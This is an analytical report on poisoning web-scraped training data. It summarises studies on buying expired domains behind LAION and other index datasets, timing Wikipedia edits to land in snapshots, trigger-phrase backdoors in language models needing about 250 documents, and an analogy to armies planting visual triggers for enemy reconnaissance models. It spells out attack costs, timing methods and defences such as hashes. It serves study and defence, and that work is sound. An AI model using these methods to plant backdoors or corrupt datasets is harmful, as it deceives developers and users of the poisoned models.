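# Poisoning of Web-Scraped Datasets and What It Shows About Misleading Military Reconnaissance

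## How scraped pages and reconnaissance images become training data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. During training, an algorithm runs a machine-learning model over thousands or billions of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit, so anyone who can change the examples can influence how the model behaves. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces data poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

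Poisoning became a larger worry once developers began to gather data from places they do not control. They train the largest language and image models on data collected by crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy what they find. Armed forces train models on pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, and those pictures show things that belong to other people, some of them enemies with a reason to mislead. Website owners and artists have already tried to influence models by changing the content that crawlers copy, and researchers have measured how much effect such people could have. Far fewer researchers have asked whether an army could do the same to an enemy that trains models on reconnaissance images of it. Any answer has to rely on the civilian evidence, and it is hard to decide how much of that evidence applies to reconnaissance.

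In this report, "the collector" means whoever gathers the data, such as a crawler's operator or a military reconnaissance service. "The observed party" means whoever controls what the collector sees, such as a website owner, an artist or an army under surveillance.

### Three aims

If an army parks its trucks in rows on a concrete lot at a depot, an enemy can photograph them from orbit and use the photographs, with many others, to train a model that finds military vehicles in new images. The army might want any of three things from that model.

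One aim is to cause errors only on chosen inputs, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. For example, the model mistakes one brigade's trucks for civilian vehicles but is right about everything else. Another is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model would find trucks reliably but miss any truck with a certain pattern on its roof. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such attacks, which it calls cloaking, on object detectors, models that both locate and name the objects in an image. The crudest aim is general degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning. It makes the model worse at finding vehicles of every kind, and the enemy will usually notice because the model's ordinary accuracy scores fall.

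A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two aims do, because the trigger has to appear in both the training images and the images given to the finished model. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both. Someone who plants pictures on the web may have no way to put a trigger in the images that the finished model processes. The depot's owner can do this more easily, because the army will drive the same trucks in war that stand on the lot in peacetime.

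### From the scene to the training set

Suppose a photograph of the depot first appears on a web page controlled by a hobbyist, with the caption "army trucks at a depot". A crawler records the picture's address, and software extracts the caption from the page's code to use as the label, which states what the picture shows. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes several well-known image datasets built this way, which are far too large for anyone to check by eye.

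Some collectors publish an index dataset, a list of web addresses with captions or labels, such as LAION-5B with its five billion entries. Each user downloads the content later, so someone can swap the picture behind a listed address in the meantime (split-view poisoning). Other collectors distribute a snapshot, a fixed copy of changing content taken at one time, as Wikipedia does. If the snapshot schedule is known, someone can edit a page just before it is copied (frontrunning poisoning).

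The developer then curates the download by removing duplicates, filtering it and selecting for quality, and trains the model on what remains. Curation can remove planted material, but Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that it can also strip away the surface oddities that would have revealed the manipulation.

A satellite now photographs the same depot. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) gives a detailed public account of how such an image can become training data. The team came from the Pentagon's innovation unit, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services. They chose 60 classes of object, including "vehicle lot", which fits a depot fairly well. They took the coordinates of mines, ports,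 airfields and similar places from open databases, searched the satellite images by hand to confirm that the wanted objects were there, and cut the areas into one-kilometre squares. Where several passes covered the same ground, they sometimes chose among them to vary the weather. Trained annotators at a single facility then drew a box round every object. They used a specific label, such as "cargo truck", when they were sure, and otherwise a general one, such as "truck".

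Three rounds of checking followed. Annotators reviewed one another's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and missed objects. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled six squares from each batch themselves and sent back any batch whose labels differed too much from their own. The finished dataset contained about a million labelled objects from more than 1,400 square kilometres, and the team cut the squares into smaller tiles to train a detector.

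The hobbyist controls every pixel of the picture on the page, while the depot's owner controls only how things are painted and where vehicles are parked. The rest of the reconnaissance image depends on the sensor, the light, the viewing angle and the collector's image corrections. At xView's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof of a truck two and a half metres wide is about eight pixels across.

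Classified work appears to divide the labour much as xView did, though how closely it follows xView is not public. NGA (2024) capped its Sequoia labelling contract, its largest such effort to date, at $708 million over up to seven years. The start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* describes the labelling as a foundation for Maven, the US programme that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery. Civilian teams also still use large numbers of human labellers. For *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 annotators labelled building damage in 43,223 image tiles from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites, with a review and a final committee to check their work.

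### Labels, rates and success

Suppose the depot's owner paints a pattern on the truck roofs, and the enemy's annotator still labels them trucks. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the content but the label still looks correct to a reviewer. NIST considers it the realistic case when someone other than the attacker does the labelling, and adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels. Earlier experiments with physical triggers nevertheless used false labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) points out that an inspector can easily find and remove such samples because the picture contradicts the label. Decoys don't fit neatly into either category, because an annotator who labels a rubber truck "truck" has given it a false label that looks correct.

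The poisoning rate is the share of the training samples that the attacker controls. If the attacker supplies ten images of marked trucks in a set of a thousand, the rate is 1 per cent. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) instead divides the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones, so 300 poisoned samples in a thousand give a rate of 43 per cent rather than 30. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If the attacker wants the model to miss marked trucks, and it misses them in 60 of 100 images, the rate is 60 per cent.

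Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested data poisoning in *AutoDetect* on a small collection of photographs of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They pasted a square patch into some of the training images, relabelled those images "military truck", and trained two common detectors.

| Poisoning rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% (one detector only) | 10.0% |
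| 30% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 52.2% |

In the run that reached 52.2 per cent, the detector's score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, a drop that testers would almost certainly notice. The success figures probably also overstate the patch's effect. In many cases, the detectors put unpatched vehicles into the wrong class as often as patched ones, which suggests that the false labels caused errors with or without the patch.

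### The analogy and its limits

With both the hobbyist's page and the depot, the attacker controls what the collector records but has no access to the collector's computers. The collector brings the altered material into training by following its own routine. Hershkovitz notes that, in general, a poisoner need not hack the system's code or network. Liezenga and colleagues describe the military version, in which an adversary attaches patches to buildings or vehicles that it expects the defender to record. Physical objects suit this purpose because, as *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) notes, an attacker who uses them does not need to control the software that processes the images.

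The analogy covers only poisoning in which the depot's owner changes the scene in front of the sensor. Breaking into the enemy's archive and editing the files would also poison the data, but that is a computer intrusion, and its difficulty depends on the enemy's network security. Bribing someone at the labelling contractor to mark army trucks as civilian ones is espionage. Much of the military writing on poisoning concerns such routes. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who argues for covert poisoning of enemy models in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), rates a compromised engineer on the enemy's side as the most effective route and the riskiest. Shaza Arif, writing for The Forge, an Australian defence site, lists sensors, communication links and the points where data is stored or labelled as possible targets.

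Evasion, which means fooling a trained model while it is in use, is easier to mistake for poisoning because the same paint could do either. TNO (2023) places poisoning in the training data and evasion in the inputs to a model already in service. NIST cites researchers who misled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, without tampering with its training. A roof pattern that exploits an existing weakness in the enemy's model is also evasion. If the pattern works only because earlier photographs of it were used in training, it is a backdoor. In principle, one can tell the two apart by testing whether a model trained without the depot's images makes the same mistake.

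### Five points of comparison

Within the shared structure the two cases can still differ a great deal, and the differences fall under five heads.

1. Knowledge of what the collector will take. An index dataset's published list shows anyone exactly which addresses its users will download. The depot's owner can assume that satellites photograph the lot, but cannot assume that anybody selects those photographs for training.
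2. Knowledge of when. Carlini and colleagues could predict to the minute when Wikipedia's snapshot would reach a given article. Satellites keep to predictable orbits as well, yet the xView team chose among passes, so a timetable of passes does not reveal which one ends up in a training set.
3. Control of labels. The author of a web page writes the caption that the crawler takes, whereas someone who acquires a listed address later is stuck with the old caption. The depot's owner never writes the label and can influence it only through what the annotator sees.
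4. Cost per sample. On the web a sample costs little more than a file on a server. At the depot it costs paint, vehicles and soldiers' time, although one truck photographed on twenty passes could yield twenty samples.
5. The defender's chance of noticing, the defender being the collector. Few people ever look at the pictures in a web-scale dataset. People looked at every square of xView, but they were checking labels against pictures, and a truck with a strange roof and the label "truck" would satisfy them. An intelligence analyst who watches the depot for other reasons might still wonder about the new paint.

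Detection also depends on the poisoning rate, which is the share of the data the attacker controls. NIST reports that filters catch poisoned samples better when this share is large, so adding samples to improve an attack's chance of success also makes it more likely to be discovered.

### When a finding applies

A civilian finding applies to military collection if it would still hold with a depot in place of the web page. This requires that the attacker in the experiment had no powers that the depot's owner lacks, and that the result depends on a step both pipelines share. For example, if an experiment showed that a few altered images with correct labels reliably change a detector, the finding would carry over as long as the alteration was visible from orbit, because detectors learn from satellite tiles much as they learn from web photographs. Buying an expired web domain also gives an outsider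 control over what a collector takes, but the domain's price does not carry over because it comes from a market in web addresses, and depots have no equivalent market.

A poisoning experiment on military images does not necessarily show what the depot's owner could do. Liezenga and colleagues used pictures of tanks, but their attacker pasted patches in digitally and rewrote the labels, and the owner can do neither. Being unable to paste patches may matter less than being unable to change labels. In face-recognition experiments with objects such as sunglasses as triggers, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that digitally inserted objects could stand in for real ones during training, though at far closer range than a satellite's. Even with control of the labels, the attack on military vehicles needed 30 per cent of the training images, and its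 success rate never reached 40 per cent. An attacker without that control would be unlikely to do as well with fewer images.

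## Measurements of how much web data an outsider could control

In TNO's experiment on tanks and trucks, the experimenters chose to let the attacker control up to 40 per cent of the training images. Carlini and colleagues criticised earlier research for mostly passing over how an attacker gets material into a training set, and they set out to answer that question for web data. They took their measurements in 2022 and 2023 and published the final version of the paper in 2024.

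The team assumed an attacker with little skill or money and no inside help, who cannot add or remove addresses in a published list or rewrite the captions. They used 0.01 per cent of the data as a benchmark because poisoning that much or less had often been enough in earlier training experiments on unchecked web data. In their own training run, swapping images had an effect at an even lower rate.

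### Why index datasets go stale

The pictures behind LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. Storing and serving that much data is expensive, and distributing other people's photographs raises copyright and privacy problems. Publishing only the pictures' web addresses avoids these difficulties but leaves the pictures in the hands of website owners. The 408 million images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, were on about 5.6 million domains. The owners of those domains continue to delete files, shrink pictures, redesign pages, or stop paying for the domain name.

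Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could exploit expired domains. Holders lease domain names, usually for a year, and anyone can take over a name if its holder doesn't renew the lease. The new holder then decides what to send when a program requests a picture that used to be there. They don't need to know when a program will make that request, because every later download gets the new content.

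Several papers have measured how many links in these lists no longer work. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10 per cent of LAION-5B's links dead. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for DataComp, a newer index dataset. At the time of the count, a crawler had tried 371.8 million of DataComp's addresses, and 76.1 per cent had returned a file. Only 39.6 per cent yielded a usable image, mainly because many of the files were too small. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined a thousand DataComp addresses that no longer worked and found that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had records of 21.3 per cent of them, most going back to before 2022. The lost images, whose captions remain in the list, had scored slightly higher on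 DataComp's own measure of quality than those that still downloaded, so the losses are not limited to low-quality images.

An outsider can take control of a dead link only if its whole domain has lapsed and is for sale, which is much rarer than a dead link alone. Most links presumably die because someone deleted the file but still pays for the domain, or because the site blocks crawlers.

Researchers tend to skip dead links as a nuisance. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled LAION addresses at random until it had 10,000 that responded. This is a sensible way to get a sample, but a server that responds may no longer hold the picture that the caption describes, and a domain with a new owner would pass the check. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that link rot in LAION-5B prevents anyone from fully reproducing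 the dataset and makes poisoning possible.

### Counting the domains for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres in different parts of the world to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned a "no such name" response, which rules out sites that were merely down for a day. Expired domains are not always for sale, so they counted one as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who pick up lapsed domains to resell, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

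They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar and worked down the ranking until a hypothetical budget of $10,000 ran out. They had checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so they may have missed bargains further down, and they present the resulting shares as minimums. In the table, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face contain images of faces, mostly of celebrities, labelled with names. The other seven datasets pair images with captions from web pages.

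| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
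| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

Controlling the benchmark share of 0.01 per cent cost far less than $10,000. The paper's text puts the price at under $60 a year for at least that share of each dataset, although the graph's caption qualifies this with "often". For LAION-400M, 0.01 per cent is about 40,800 images, so each image costs roughly 0.15 cents.

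That price holds only for the first purchases. An attacker would start with cheap domains that host thousands of listed images, and would have to pay more per image afterwards. In LAION-400M, $10,000 buys at least 0.06 per cent of the images, or about 245,000, at an average of up to four cents each. That is some 167 times the original $60 for perhaps six times the images. The figures therefore support the claim that control of a small share of the data is very cheap, but the $60 price can't be extrapolated to a large share. All the expired domains together would account for less than 1 per cent of LAION-400M.

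An outsider could buy a larger percentage of the old face datasets because older lists have had more time to decay, but that percentage can amount to few images. PubFig has only about 60,000 images, so the 0.48 per cent that $10,000 could buy is fewer than 300, at up to $35 each. A domain costs about the same whether it hosts one listed image or ten thousand, so the low price per image depends on lists so large that some abandoned sites appear in them thousands of times.

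Newly published datasets are also vulnerable. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an outsider could already control 0.15 per cent of its images by buying expired domains for less than $10,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the earliest sites had lapsed before publication.

An attacker cannot change the old captions but can read them first and buy only domains whose captions suit the purpose. This raises the cost, because those domains will seldom be the cheapest.

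### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so someone who still trains on a copy made in 2021 is safe. By 2022 several of the lists were years old, and the team bought domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded the pictures from the web.

For each dataset, the researchers bought the three available domains that hosted the most listed images and three others at random. For six months from August 2022, a simple server recorded every request to these domains. It answered image requests with a standard "file not found" message, so downloaders lost nothing they would otherwise have had. Each domain's front page explained the study and offered to return the name to its previous owner, but nobody wrote in. The purchases also put the price estimate into practice. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini described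 them as giving the team control of 0.01 per cent of each dataset.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers and other visitors that were not downloading a dataset. Carlini and colleagues counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's pictures on the team's six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of all its requests also had to be for those pictures. For CC3M, the rule cut the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. The order of the requests was further evidence that the rule worked. Conceptual 12M lists its pictures in random order, so only someone working from the published list would request them in that order. Most of these visitors did, some in a few hours and others over several weeks.

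The team concluded that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in the six months, but their own numbers do not quite match. The monthly minimums in the table add up to 115, or 690 over six months, and the 64 addresses for CC3M seem inconsistent with the table's 29 downloads. An estimate of several hundred is safe on any of these figures. The rule probably also missed some downloads, because it assumed that each user worked from a single internet address.

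The count also missed people who downloaded only part of a list, which is the usual practice with the largest lists. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. An attacker who bought domains in the larger list would also reach users of such subsets, provided the subsets included images from those domains. The logs don't show who the downloaders were or what they did with the images. Some may have trained large models, and others may have been students trying out a tool.

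### The search for earlier attacks

The weakness had existed for years and was easy to exploit, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

For CC3M, the researchers had the original images and checked every domain with more than ten. A comparison by visual similarity found one suspect, a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any difference between the files, added two more domains, but both were false alarms. In each case, the registration had lapsed for a time, but the owner was the same and the site had only saved its images in a new format.

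LAION-400M was harder to check for changes because nobody had kept the original files. The team had only numerical summaries of the images, which a model called CLIP had computed when the dataset was made, and they compared these with images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, more than 40 per cent of the dataset. About three-quarters of the domains hosted at least one changed image. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

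This is decent evidence that nobody had bought domains on a large scale to poison these two datasets by the summer of 2022, but weaker evidence against a small attack. A few thousand domains are a tiny part of 5.6 million, and an attacker who altered pictures only slightly could have stayed under the similarity threshold. The search would also have missed a website owner who changed the pictures without selling the site. Anyone who looks for poisoned images by looking for changed ones also has to sort through tens of millions of harmless resized photographs and replacement banners.

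### Predicting when Wikipedia will be copied

Split-view poisoning needs lasting control of an address, but on Wikipedia even a brief edit can have a lasting effect on training data. Anyone can change almost any page, and volunteers tend to reverse bad edits, often within minutes. However, Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site and instead offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which many developers use. A bad edit that is on the page when the snapshot reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later and more varied collection of training text.

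In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel. Each took a block of articles, ordered by identification number, and went through it from first to last, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the progress of the job live, and the programs kept almost the same pace each time. An article that a program reached nine hours into one snapshot would therefore come up about nine hours into the next:

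predicted copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

The snapshots do not record when a program reached each article, so Carlini and colleagues estimated these times from Wikipedia's public record of edits. If a snapshot contains one edit to an article but not the next, the program copied the article between the two. This gap is often days long, but neighboring articles in the same queue narrow it considerably. The resulting estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. When the team used them to predict copying times for the next snapshot, most predictions were right to within about half an hour.

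An attacker whose timing may be off by half an hour risks editing the page after the program has copied it, or so early that a volunteer removes the edit first. To see how long bad edits last, the team searched every edit between January 2021 and June 2022 for comments that editors typically use when they undo something. Half of the undone edits had lasted no more than about five minutes, but about 35 per cent had lasted over half an hour, about 32 per cent over an hour, and roughly a tenth more than a day. These figures leave out bad edits that nobody undid, so a subtle falsehood would probably survive longer than they suggest.

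The last step combined the two uncertainties. For every article, the team had an earliest and a latest time at which the program could have copied it. They counted an edit as a failure if it came after the earliest time, and otherwise gave it the probability of surviving until the latest time:

share of edits copied = average over all articles of (1 if the edit precedes the earliest copying time, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody reverts it before the latest copying time)

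The researchers tried many lead times and kept the one that gave the highest share, 6.5 per cent. This is far below the third or so of bad edits that last an hour, because the calculation assumes the worse case for the attacker at both ends of the interval. In one respect it favours the attacker, because they chose the best lead time with hindsight. A real attacker would have to estimate it from earlier snapshots, which the researchers did not expect to be difficult.

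If someone edited every English Wikipedia article once at the best moment, at least 6.5 per cent of the edits would reach the snapshot. The paper presents this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could have poisoned, which is misleading because no one could make that many edits. Wikipedia limits how fast a user can edit and blocks the internet addresses of vandals, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would keep the real figure lower. Someone who edited a hundred articles could expect six or seven of the edits to get through, or more with repeated attempts. That may be plenty for an attacker who cares about a handful of topics, but it is a minute part of the encyclopedia. The paper also compares 6.5 per cent with the much lower poisoning rates that earlier attacks had needed, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. A fair comparison would use the number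 of edits an attacker could make before being blocked, which the team did not estimate.

The researchers did not test the attack. They made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought it wrong to burden its volunteers, and they based the whole estimate on records of what other people had done.

Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed. The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95 per cent to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. In 22 of the 35, an attacker would have done better than in English. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the copying times are easier to predict. The very low results may understate the risk, because the team could not estimate copying times precisely in editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, and their method gives a lower result when the times are uncertain.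 Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### Hashes and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The maintainer computes a hash for each image when first collecting it and publishes the hashes with the image addresses. The download program then recomputes each hash and discards any image whose hash doesn't match, including any that an attacker has swapped in.

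Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but hardly anyone used them. Neither dataset had an official download program, and only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each could check the hashes. LAION-5B's hash was less useful because it covered the text of the web address and caption, which an attacker would leave alone, not the image.

The team wrote to every maintainer, and six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Anyone who downloads one of these six datasets with the option on is fully protected. VGG Face was left with no hashes and COYO-700M with perceptual ones, which tolerate harmless edits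 because they stay the same when an image changes only slightly. Perceptual hashes offer little security, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original.

The team's test on CC3M showed the drawback of strict hashes. Of the dataset's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the hash of the 2018 version. Website owners had changed the other 1.8 million, presumably mostly by resizing, cropping or compressing them. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore loses about 60 per cent of the available images to exclude the fraction of a per cent that might be poisoned. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because, according to the paper, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". There are no figures on how many users turn the check on.

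The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets published without hashes, a standard protection, and so reveals no new flaw in any security method. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked hashes, and that three more had come out without them since the findings were first posted. Both points are fair. The study mainly shows how careless collectors were in 2022, and it provides little evidence of what an attacker could do against a careful one.

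A maintainer can also remove the problem by storing copies of the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers store all the images and replace any they have to withdraw with a similar picture from a reserve of about 25 million. They can do this because they understand the images to be in the public domain, which is true of only a small part of the web. Images under Creative Commons licences, which let others share them, would be another source, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* notes that they rarely have the captions that image generators need for training. Storage, like a hash, protects only against changes made after the maintainer collects a picture, so a picture that was already poisoned stays poisoned in the archive.

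### Random order and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to make frontrunning harder, both of which force a bad edit to survive for longer.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. An attacker who knew the day of the copying would then not know what time a given article would be copied, and to be certain of success would have to keep the bad edit on the page until the copying finished. The paper gives 2.5 hours as the average time English Wikipedia's volunteers take to catch vandalism. If the copying takes 24 hours, a bad edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a one-in-ten chance of being copied, so random order would protect about 89.5 per cent of articles. This estimate assumes that the attacker gives up after the first reversal. An attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit, which would weaken the protection.

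The other proposal is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time before releasing it. The team estimated that a one-day window would raise the share of bad edits caught to 90 per cent, from 50 per cent with a five-minute window, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. Only trusted moderators' corrections can count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good material.

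Neither measure helps much where few people monitor edits. An attacker could pick neglected articles or a language with few moderators, which already include some of the easiest targets. Both measures also work only if someone recognises the edit as bad. A series of small changes that look reasonable to a human reader but push a model in some direction would outlast any realistic waiting period.

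Carlini and colleagues had no ready defense for broad web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Nobody has a trusted original to compare a page with, no moderators check the changes, and a legitimate page may change completely overnight. The researchers suggest that a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites, but they left the details to later work.

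### Changes since the measurements

No one appears to have published a new count of buyable domains, so the $60 price dates from 2022. LAION has since withdrawn the original LAION-5B because it contained child sexual abuse material, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* used the filtered replacement for one part of it. The replacement is still a list of addresses, so in principle it has the same weakness. If the pattern across the ten datasets is a guide, the lists from 2021 and 2022 now have a larger share of their images on expired domains than when the team counted, and that share would grow each year the lists aren't refreshed.

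Wikipedia's snapshots have changed more. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish files from a new export system alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia, 2026). The new system draws on a large table that holds the current version of every page. The foundation updates this table daily (Wikimedia, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025), and in the original design a stream of page changes feeds it (Wikimedia, *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*).

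The timetable that Carlini and colleagues reconstructed, with a separate copying time for each article, probably doesn't fit these new files. That may not make an attacker's task harder. If the export takes every page from the same daily update, an attacker would need to learn only one cut-off time for the whole encyclopedia. A monthly schedule halves the number of opportunities, but each copy remains the latest one for longer. No one seems to have measured how well a timed edit would work against the new system.

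Part of the old system is still running. Wikimedia's download page now links to the new files, but Wikimedia had no plan to stop producing the older file of articles and templates, which is the obvious choice for someone training a language model. The foundation said it made the change for greater stability, and the announced plans include neither a random order nor a holding period. The new files come with hashes (Wikimedia, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025), so a user can confirm that a file arrived intact, but a false sentence that was in the table at the time of the export will still pass the check.

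Developers can also get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers monthly snapshots and a live stream of every change. A developer who follows the stream receives a bad edit almost at once and the correction later. The edit does damage only if it is still in place when that developer freezes a copy for training, and an outsider usually cannot learn that date.

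## Training experiments on how many planted samples change a model

Controlling 0.01 per cent of a dataset is useful to an attacker only if that is enough to change what the model learns. Three teams have tested this by poisoning their own copies of training data and training models on them. In two of the experiments, between 250 and 1,000 samples were enough to change models trained on very large datasets. In the third, on military vehicles, the attack had little effect until the attacker controlled 30 to 40 per cent of the images. The military attack also needed more samples than the other two, but the difference is much smaller in number of samples than in percentages.

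### One picture under a thousand captions

Carlini and colleagues poisoned a copy of LAION-400M to see what their attacker, who can swap pictures but not rewrite captions, could do to a model. They trained a model of the CLIP type, which turns both pictures and pieces of text into lists of numbers called vectors. Training moves each picture's vector closer to the vector of its caption. To classify a new picture, the user supplies some candidate labels and takes the closest:

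predicted label = the label whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction.

Because the captions were fixed, the team looked for captions that already contained the right word. For the label "apple", they would take 1,000 captions containing that word and replace all their pictures with copies of a single picture of something else. They did this for ten labels, each with its own picture. They also paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe, to try to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject the harmless picture. That filter also compares vectors. For either attack, an outsider could have bought the necessary domains for $1,000 or less.

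After training, the model gave the intended wrong label to six of the ten pictures, and the filter rejected at least nine of the other ten. A thousand pictures are 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, and fewer might have worked too, since the team tried no smaller number. Training was so expensive that all twenty attacks shared one run. Ten pictures are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The result does show that a share this small can be enough, and it improves on earlier work, in which the dataset had only 3 million images and the attacker wrote the captions.

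The attack is also narrower than it appears from the figures. The model learned to mislabel one exact picture after seeing a thousand copies of it in each of 32 passes through the data. The depot's owner couldn't plant copies of the image the enemy will want to classify, because nobody has taken it yet and no two satellite images are identical. A developer who removed duplicates before training would also have deleted nearly all the copies, and the paper describes no such step.

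### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows. Earlier experiments on language models had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for the largest models.

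The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

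Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

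The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The effect was much the same in both, although the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest model. One likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't change what the model learns to produce after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

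The researchers repeated the test with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, using a half-trained version of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The samples were less effective when many appeared in the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

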